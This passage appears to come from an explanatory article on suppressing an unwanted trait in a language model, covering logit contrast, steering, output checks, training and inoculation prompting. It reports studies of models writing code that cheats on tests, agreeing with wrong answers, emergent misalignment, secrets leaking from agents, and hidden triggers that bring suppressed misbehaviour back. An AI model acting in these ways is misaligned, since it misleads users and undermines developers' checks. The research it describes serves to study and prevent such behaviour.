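z = z_wizard − β(z_magic − z_plain)

where each z on the right stands for the logits under one of the three prompts and β sets how much to subtract. As an invented example, a reply has reached "I'll" and can continue with only "conjure" or "find".

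| Logits | "conjure" | "find" | Probability of "conjure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wizard" prompt | 3 | 4 | 27% |
| Prompt that requests magic | 5 | 3 | 88% |
| The same prompt without the request | 1 | 4 | 5% |
| Result with β = 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 3% |

In this example, the subtraction leaves the rest of the "wizard" prompt's effect in place. In practice, the request for magic will also change other things, such as sentence length, and the subtraction will push against those changes. It could also suppress "spell" when an assistant needs to ask how to spell a surname.

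The method runs the model three times for each token. Dong and colleagues showed that a better contrast prompt can greatly improve results, but they were strengthening roles rather than removing associations.

### Steering and erasing activations

With activation steering, the shop would find the direction that separates replies with and without magic imagery, and subtract a fixed amount of it as the model writes. Concept erasure uses the same direction but removes only what is present. If h stands for the activations and v for a direction of length 1, the new activations are

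h − (h · v)v

For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). An activation with no component along v does not change.

The closest evidence on removing an unwanted association comes from one small model playing the word game Taboo. Steering the model away from the concepts behind the forbidden words worked less well than listing the words in the prompt. Steering too strongly can also ruin the text.

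*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a way to limit this damage. The method adds vectors to the activations just before the model computes its logits. It repeatedly generates a batch of replies, scores them and adjusts the vectors to favour the better replies. A penalty limits how much the vectors change the model's token probabilities, rather than their length, because two vectors of the same length can have very different effects. For example, a vector that raised every logit equally would receive no penalty, because the probabilities would stay the same.

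On tasks involving human preferences and writing code, the method found higher-scoring replies on average than the alternatives in six of seven combinations of model and task. Its replies were about as varied and coherent as those from best-of-N sampling, which generates several replies and keeps the highest-scoring one. The shop could use a scorer that deducts points for magic imagery, but Entesari and colleagues didn't test anything similar.

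### Checking replies and trying again

The harness can also check each reply for magic imagery and request another if it finds any. If the check catches 80% of the magical replies and never rejects a good one, the "wizard" prompt's rate falls from 23% to about 5.6% (0.046/0.816). The shop would need an average of about 1.2 drafts and 1.2 checks per reply.

This calculation assumes that every draft is equally likely to contain magic. But if a customer jokes about wands, the model may produce one magical draft after another, so the harness needs a retry limit and a plain fallback reply. The checker may also reject good replies, for example when a customer has ordered a wizard costume. The method seems promising for visible imagery because the shop can measure the checker's errors directly, but the evidence for it comes from tests on other tasks.

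A check is much less reliable when the aim is secrecy. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's ordinary replies carry some information about a secret in its context, even when the model correctly refuses to reveal it. A model trained to extract such secrets recovered full Social Security numbers from agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper concludes that training and output filters aren't enough to prevent these leaks. In the wizard case, an influence too faint for a customer to notice is harmless, but a company with a real secret should keep that secret out of the context.

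### Training a model to avoid a topic

If an association appears under many different prompts, changing one prompt won't remove it. The developer may then have to change the training, as OpenAI did when it removed the reward that had favoured goblins.

In an early experiment, *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024), Castricato, Lile and colleagues trained models to avoid a topic on request. They used invented conversations in which the model had to avoid one subject, the "pink elephant", and discuss another instead. A model revised replies that mentioned the forbidden subject, and training then made each revised reply more likely relative to the original.

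After this training, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model avoided the subject significantly better than Meta's own chat version and about as well as GPT-4. Such training targets a named subject, so it is fairly clear whether a reply complies. A developer could make similar pairs with and without magic imagery, but would have to write or generate them, pay for the training and check that it hadn't harmed other abilities.

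### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes the training data contain an unwanted trait that is hard to remove. For example, the shop might have thousands of excellent past replies, most of them with magic imagery. With inoculation prompting, the shop would leave the replies unchanged and put an instruction such as "You love magic imagery" before each one during fine-tuning, then omit the instruction from the finished service. The aim is for the model to learn the support skills in general, but to use the imagery only when the instruction is present.

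The usual explanation relies on log loss. Suppose a model gives a magical reply a probability of 0.1% without the instruction and 95% with it. The loss falls from about 6.9 to 0.05, so training has little reason to make magic more likely in general. (The probabilities are invented, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm.)

Two groups published the method in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in capitalised Spanish. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English but still often used capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. A model fine-tuned without the instruction used Spanish about 60% of the time, while one trained with the instruction on the Spanish half reliably answered in French.

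Tan and colleagues also tested emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompt greatly reduced this effect for three datasets. A prompt of similar form that didn't mention the bad behaviour did not work, so the meaning of the instruction mattered.

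Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, studied four unwanted behaviours: writing code that cheats on tests, relying on a false pattern in restaurant reviews, agreeing with wrong answers, and writing toxic replies. Adding suitable instructions to the training prompts reduced all four with little loss of the wanted skill. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to work better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they checked. Developers can therefore compare instructions before training.

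The effect could still depend on a single word. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" helped reduce agreement with wrong answers, but it worked much less well when "Respond" replaced "Behave". Wichers and colleagues add that the developer has to know the unwanted behaviour in advance, that longer training sometimes weakened the effect, and that some models became more willing to follow harmful requests.

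### Why inoculated traits can return

A replication by Riché and Warncke (2026), *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, raised doubts about the explanation. They point out that a model can tie everything it learns to any fixed prompt used throughout training. Removing the prompt then weakens both good and bad traits, even if the prompt is unrelated to them.

Riché and Warncke tested this in seven setups from the two original papers. In several, irrelevant training prompts also suppressed traits, and inoculation prompts often weakened the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. In one test meant to teach French but not playfulness, using thousands of rephrasings of the instruction recovered most of the French and only a little playfulness. In most other setups, rephrasing also brought back more of the unwanted trait. They conclude that inoculation has a real effect,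 but that some of the reported benefit comes from the change of prompt. They couldn't say how much of it does, because they mostly used small models and trained each version only once.

An inoculated trait can also return when a later prompt resembles the training instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculation often eliminated bad behaviour on standard tests, but certain prompts still triggered it, including harmless ones and even ones that meant the opposite of the training instruction. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts brought back more of the behaviour when their activations were closer to those of the training prompt. Similarity between activations predicted this better than the text alone, so a developer can't rely on a list of similar-looking phrases to find every trigger.

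In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) reduced the problem with a small set of clean examples, which showed the wanted trait without the unwanted one. These made up 5% of the data and were repeated until they made up 25% of the training. The clean examples had varied ordinary prompts, while all the others had the inoculation prompt. Across six setups, including one where the unwanted trait was a poetic style, this left less of the unwanted trait and more of the wanted one than inoculating everything. The unwanted trait came back when examples showing it were included in the clean set by mistake, but inoculating a few clean examples did little harm. The shop would therefore need to check its magic-free replies carefully.

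A user can still bring the trait back by typing the training instruction. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tried to prevent this with a new token that no typed text can produce. They taught the model the token's meaning with about a thousand matched pairs of answers, used the token as the training prompt, and removed it before deployment. The table compares this with the clean-example method on one model, Qwen3.6-27B, when a user typed the English instruction. Most figures are percentages of answers, and the last row is a harassment score out of 100.

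| Unwanted behaviour | Before fine-tuning | Clean-example method | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers after training on reckless sports advice | – | 32 | 0.1 |
| Misaligned answers after training on cheating | 12.0 | 14.7 | 1.6 |
| Programs that cheat on tests | 31.5 | 75.6 | 29.7 |
| Agreement with wrong answers | 51 | 50.3 | 61.5 |
| Harassment | 59 | 25.4 | 50.0 |

The token worked well for broad misalignment but failed for agreement and harassment. Even without the English instruction, the model agreed with 27.4% of wrong answers, compared with 29.8% after training with no inoculation. The token also caused another model, OLMo, to lose some of the wanted behaviour.

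Africa and Holmes conclude that the method hides the trait instead of deleting it. When they searched for a trigger using an optimiser with access to the weights, they recovered much of the trait on Gemma and some on OLMo, but did not recover it on Qwen. They also tested gradient routing, which stores what the model learns from flagged examples in extra parameters that the developer deletes before release. It removed more of the unwanted behaviour in most tests, but also lost more of the wanted behaviour on Qwen and Gemma.
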